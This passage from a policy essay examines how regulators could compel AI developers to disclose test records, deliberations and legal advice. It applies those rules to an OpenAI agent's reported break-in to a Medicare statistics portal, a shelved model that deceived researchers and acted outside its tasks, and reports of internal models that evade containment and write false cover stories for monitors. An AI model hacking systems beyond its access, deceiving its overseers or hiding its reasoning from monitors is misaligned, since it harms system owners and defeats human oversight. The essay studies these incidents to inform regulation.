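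| Wider crime-fraud exception | As above, plus a knowing breach of a safety duty that risks grave harm | It furthered the breach | More likely than not | A judge, after a private reading | The regulator | Investigation and penalties |
| Danger exception | A serious threat from a particular model | The regulator needs it to prevent the harm | Reasonable grounds | A judge, after a private reading | The regulator, and anyone who must act on the warning | Prevention only |
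| Graded rule: facts | None | It records what a model did or how it scored | None | The regulator; a court if the company refuses | The regulator | Any regulatory use |
| Graded rule: deliberations | A reportable incident, a serious threat from a particular model, or signs of deception about safety | It concerns that incident, model or statement | Reasonable grounds | The regulator, in a written order; a judge if the company objects | Named officials at the regulator | Prevention; penalties only for deliberate deception |
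| Graded rule: legal advice | Crime or fraud | It furthered the wrong | More likely than not | A judge, after a private reading | The regulator | Action over that wrong |

Some published proposals overlap with the graded rule. On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the health portal breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the most relevant ones. Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections".

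Australia created the Limited Use protections in 2024 for companies that tell the government about cyberattacks. Agencies that receive such a report generally cannot use it to enforce the law against the company, but a regulator can still use its own powers to get the same facts. The graded rule treats deliberations similarly, but it also lets a regulator demand papers that a developer would rather withhold, while the recommendations concern what developers report. The recommendations are also at an early stage. They set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

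The graded rule's approach to privilege is closer to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods's proposal for cyberattacks, which also treats technical evidence separately from the rest of an incident review.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what it did, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

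OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The email came 83 days after the breach. If OpenAI found the breach on 12 August, it took 54 days to discover it, and the email came 29 days later. A duty to report within 72 hours would then have brought the email forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline like California's by 14. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because both start when the developer discovers the incident.

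Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon now thinks it is better to notify people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. None of the four rules would have helped a regulator that didn't know about the breach, so each needs a reporting duty alongside it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome such a duty.

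If a regulator with authority over OpenAI had learned of the breach on 10 September, it could have demanded the agent's logs under any of the four rules. It could also have demanded ordinary messages about when to tell Australia, though under the graded rule only if that rule defined a reportable incident as broadly as Recommendation 3 does. SB 53's narrow definition might not cover a break-in that hurt nobody.

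On the public evidence, none of the rules would have required disclosure of legal advice about whether to notify Australia. Kwon described a delay rather than a deception, and Australia had no AI-specific reporting duty for OpenAI to break. Even a message asking a lawyer how to keep the breach secret might have stayed privileged, since silence is generally fraud only if there is a duty to speak. The danger exception would not apply either, because OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, and access to a statistics portal is unlikely to cause anyone's death.

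The rules differ on the security team's record of the breach. It is not publicly known whether lawyers directed the retrospective review. If they did so to give legal advice, OpenAI could argue in an American court that the record is privileged, and only the graded rule would still make it available.

Access to the facts is also less useful when there are too many for a regulator to review. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. No regulator could repeat that search. It would have to rely on the developer's search, so it should be able to see how that search works, ask for changes and check a sample of the runs that the search cleared.

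A random sample can be informative even if it covers only a tiny fraction of the runs. If one in 1,000 of the runs the search had cleared contained a break-in, a random sample of 3,000 of them would include at least one break-in about 95% of the time. The same sample would almost certainly miss something that happened once in a million runs, and the worst incidents may be that rare.

It is still unknown who decided to wait, whether anyone at OpenAI knew before 12 August, and whether lawyers advised on the timing. The government has published its review's recommendations but not its findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

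The review also suggested a new offence for a developer whose model causes harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This would do little to widen the crime-fraud exception, because a company's carelessness seldom involves using its lawyers. It would affect staff warnings much more, because an email like the one from Marlow's researcher could become the prosecution's best evidence that a reasonable step was available. That is a good reason to pair such an offence with limits on how the safety regulator uses deliberations, although prosecutors could still seek the email from the company under their own powers.

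### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

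OpenAI's own tests found a problem, and the company gave up a launch because of them. There is no sign of misconduct, so the wider crime-fraud exception would not apply. The danger exception probably wouldn't either, because the decision removed the risk a public release would have posed. To apply it, a judge would need evidence that OpenAI was still using the model internally in a way that threatened people outside the company.

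In principle, an agency could get more under present law. It could demand the test results and the argument over whether to release the model, if both were relevant to an inquiry within its authority. But a consumer protection agency would have to explain what an unreleased model has to do with consumers. It might say that it was checking OpenAI's public claims about how carefully the company tests its models.

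Under the graded rule, the safety regulator would get the test results without having to give a reason. It would not get the internal deliberations about the launch, because nothing in the public account meets the trigger for disclosing them, unless the test results showed a serious threat. That seems the right outcome, since the people who opposed the launch won and a regulator has little need to know who they were or how bluntly they argued.

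The regulator does need to know what the limit was. If the limit was 4%, a model that deceived researchers in 5% of trials would be a different case from one that did so in 40%, but neither the actual limit nor the model's actual rate is public. Under the graded rule, the limit OpenAI applied is a fact, while an argument about whether to raise it is a deliberation. If the company did raise it, the regulator could see the old limit, the new one and the date of the change, and ask the company for its reasons.

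The shelved model also shows a weakness in rules that compel disclosure only after wrongdoing or danger arises. Under such rules, a regulator would never see how developers make good decisions. It could not tell whether OpenAI or a rival had earlier released models with similar results. With test results from both released and shelved models, it could compare them. If a developer had released four models that scored worse than the one it shelved, the regulator would want to know why, though there might be an innocent explanation, such as a harder test.

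### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released to the public. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

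OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The report is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but it doesn't show how common they are. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the companies' staff, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. The report also doesn't give results for any test, so the sources could be describing a model that escaped its controls in half of its trials or one that did so twice.

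Nobody in the report accuses either company of a crime or fraud, and an employee's worry is not evidence of one. The first two rules would therefore keep the companies' legal advice confidential. That could change if a company had told the public or a regulator that its internal models were under control while its executives knew they were not. In its reply to Axios, neither company said that its internal models were under control.

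The danger exception fails because a judge would need evidence about a particular model, but the report describes the strongest models in general. Company leaders' statements are just as general. For example, Mills quotes a post in which Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development is "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

The graded rule would let a regulator proceed in steps. The regulator could first ask both companies for the results of their containment tests on every model in internal use, a request that needs no trigger. If the results showed that a particular model had repeatedly got past its controls, the regulator would have reasonable grounds to demand the internal deliberations about that model. A handful of minor failures would not be enough. The other rules for compelling disclosure of confidential papers require evidence at the outset, which the regulator may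 have no way of getting.

Current law could reach much of the same material, since the test results and emails are mostly unprivileged. But a consumer protection agency would again have to explain its interest in an unreleased model. California could learn from the summaries it receives about internal use that a developer had found a risk, without seeing the test results behind that conclusion.

This gap would grow if developers kept their best models to themselves, which Mills says both companies are debating. A model that is never released may have no system card, and no customer or outside researcher could notice its faults. A regulator would then depend almost entirely on what the developer was required to hand over.

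Even raw records can mislead. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A log of what a model wrote about its intentions is therefore weaker evidence than a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran. A regulator would also need people who could tell which records to trust. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where those people were in Australia's plan for a new AI regulator.

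Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Australia intends to make developers allow independent evaluations of their models. These evaluations would let officials check a developer's results, and are probably the best protection against wrong or incomplete records. They do not replace the records, because an outside team with a few weeks may miss a failure that the developer's own staff saw once in six months.

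### Objections to the four rules

Current law gives elected officials wide access to companies' files, with few limits on how they use them. An attorney general could publish an embarrassing email during a campaign, or investigate a developer for criticising the government while leaving a friendlier rival alone. Alabama's subpoena shows no sign of such motives, but it requires the names of every worried employee, which a less scrupulous official could use to pressure them.

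Under present law, a company may challenge an abusive demand in court. This is less useful against a bad motive than against a demand that is too broad, because *Morton Salt* lets an agency investigate out of "official curiosity". The graded rule would limit the safety regulator's use of deliberations and require the regulator to state its trigger in writing, so that a judge could check it. A state attorney general would keep the existing powers. A legislature worried about political misuse would have to restrict those too, for example by requiring every agency to keep employees' names confidential unless it needs them in a court case.

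Critics of extending the crime-fraud exception usually object that nobody knows what "serious safety misconduct" means. An executive who is unsure whether a shorter test is lawful might avoid asking a lawyer, in case a judge later calls the shorter test misconduct. Limiting the extension to knowing breaches of a written duty mostly answers this objection, because questions asked in good faith would stay privileged. A stronger objection is that, based on what is publicly known, the extension would have produced no additional documents in any of the three cases. It would apply only to developers that deliberately break safety law and involve their lawyers, and there may be few of them.

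Critics of the danger exception could say that estimates of danger are too easy to produce. Experts disagree so widely about AI that a regulator could nearly always find one who puts the chance of disaster above 1%, and a developer could find another who puts it far below. Requiring evidence about a particular model narrows the disagreement, because both experts must then explain the same test results. Some guesswork remains, so a judge should be much more reluctant to order disclosure of legal advice than of test data.

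Under the graded rule, staff could avoid creating written records of their deliberations by talking instead. If Marlow's executives knew that a regulator might read the minutes of their launch meeting, they could keep none. The next researcher to criticise the monitoring might get a phone call asking her not to put it in an email. Present law has the same problem, and makes those papers easier to demand than the graded rule would, but the graded rule is supposed to be an improvement.

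Even if the rule led staff to discuss risks aloud instead of in writing, a regulator would still have the test records, because a developer can't run 200 simulated attacks without writing anything down. The statute could also require a short signed record of each decision to release a model or use it widely inside the company, with the main risks, the safeguards and any formal dissent. The regulator could also question the people who were present at the discussions.

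A signed record would be blander than the actual internal debate, and some of that debate would be lost. But a company that stops writing about risk makes it harder for its own staff to learn from past decisions, so it has a reason to keep some of the discussion in writing. Banning companies from telling staff to avoid written safety warnings would also help, since one forwarded instruction could prove a violation.

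Leaks are a more serious problem for the facts than for the deliberations, because a full record of a successful hacking test shows how to carry out the attack. ABC News later obtained the email in which OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had made the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. The email included little detail about the exact method, so the leak may have done no harm, but a complete log could have helped somebody attack any similar server that was still unpatched.

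Governments take this risk seriously with their own papers. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason for withholding the full review. For AI test records, a regulator could receive scores and descriptions by default and read the details of an attack only on the developer's premises or in a secure facility, so that it would have no copy to lose. It would also need a channel for urgent notices that is staffed around the clock, so that the next notice does not wait a day and a half in a public inbox.

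The public knows the dates of OpenAI's delay partly because a senator asked for the government's correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it. If the law had made every document about the incident confidential, Australians might not have learned how long OpenAI waited or how slowly the warning moved through their own government. A confidentiality rule should therefore cover the technical details of an attack while they are dangerous, but not the dates.
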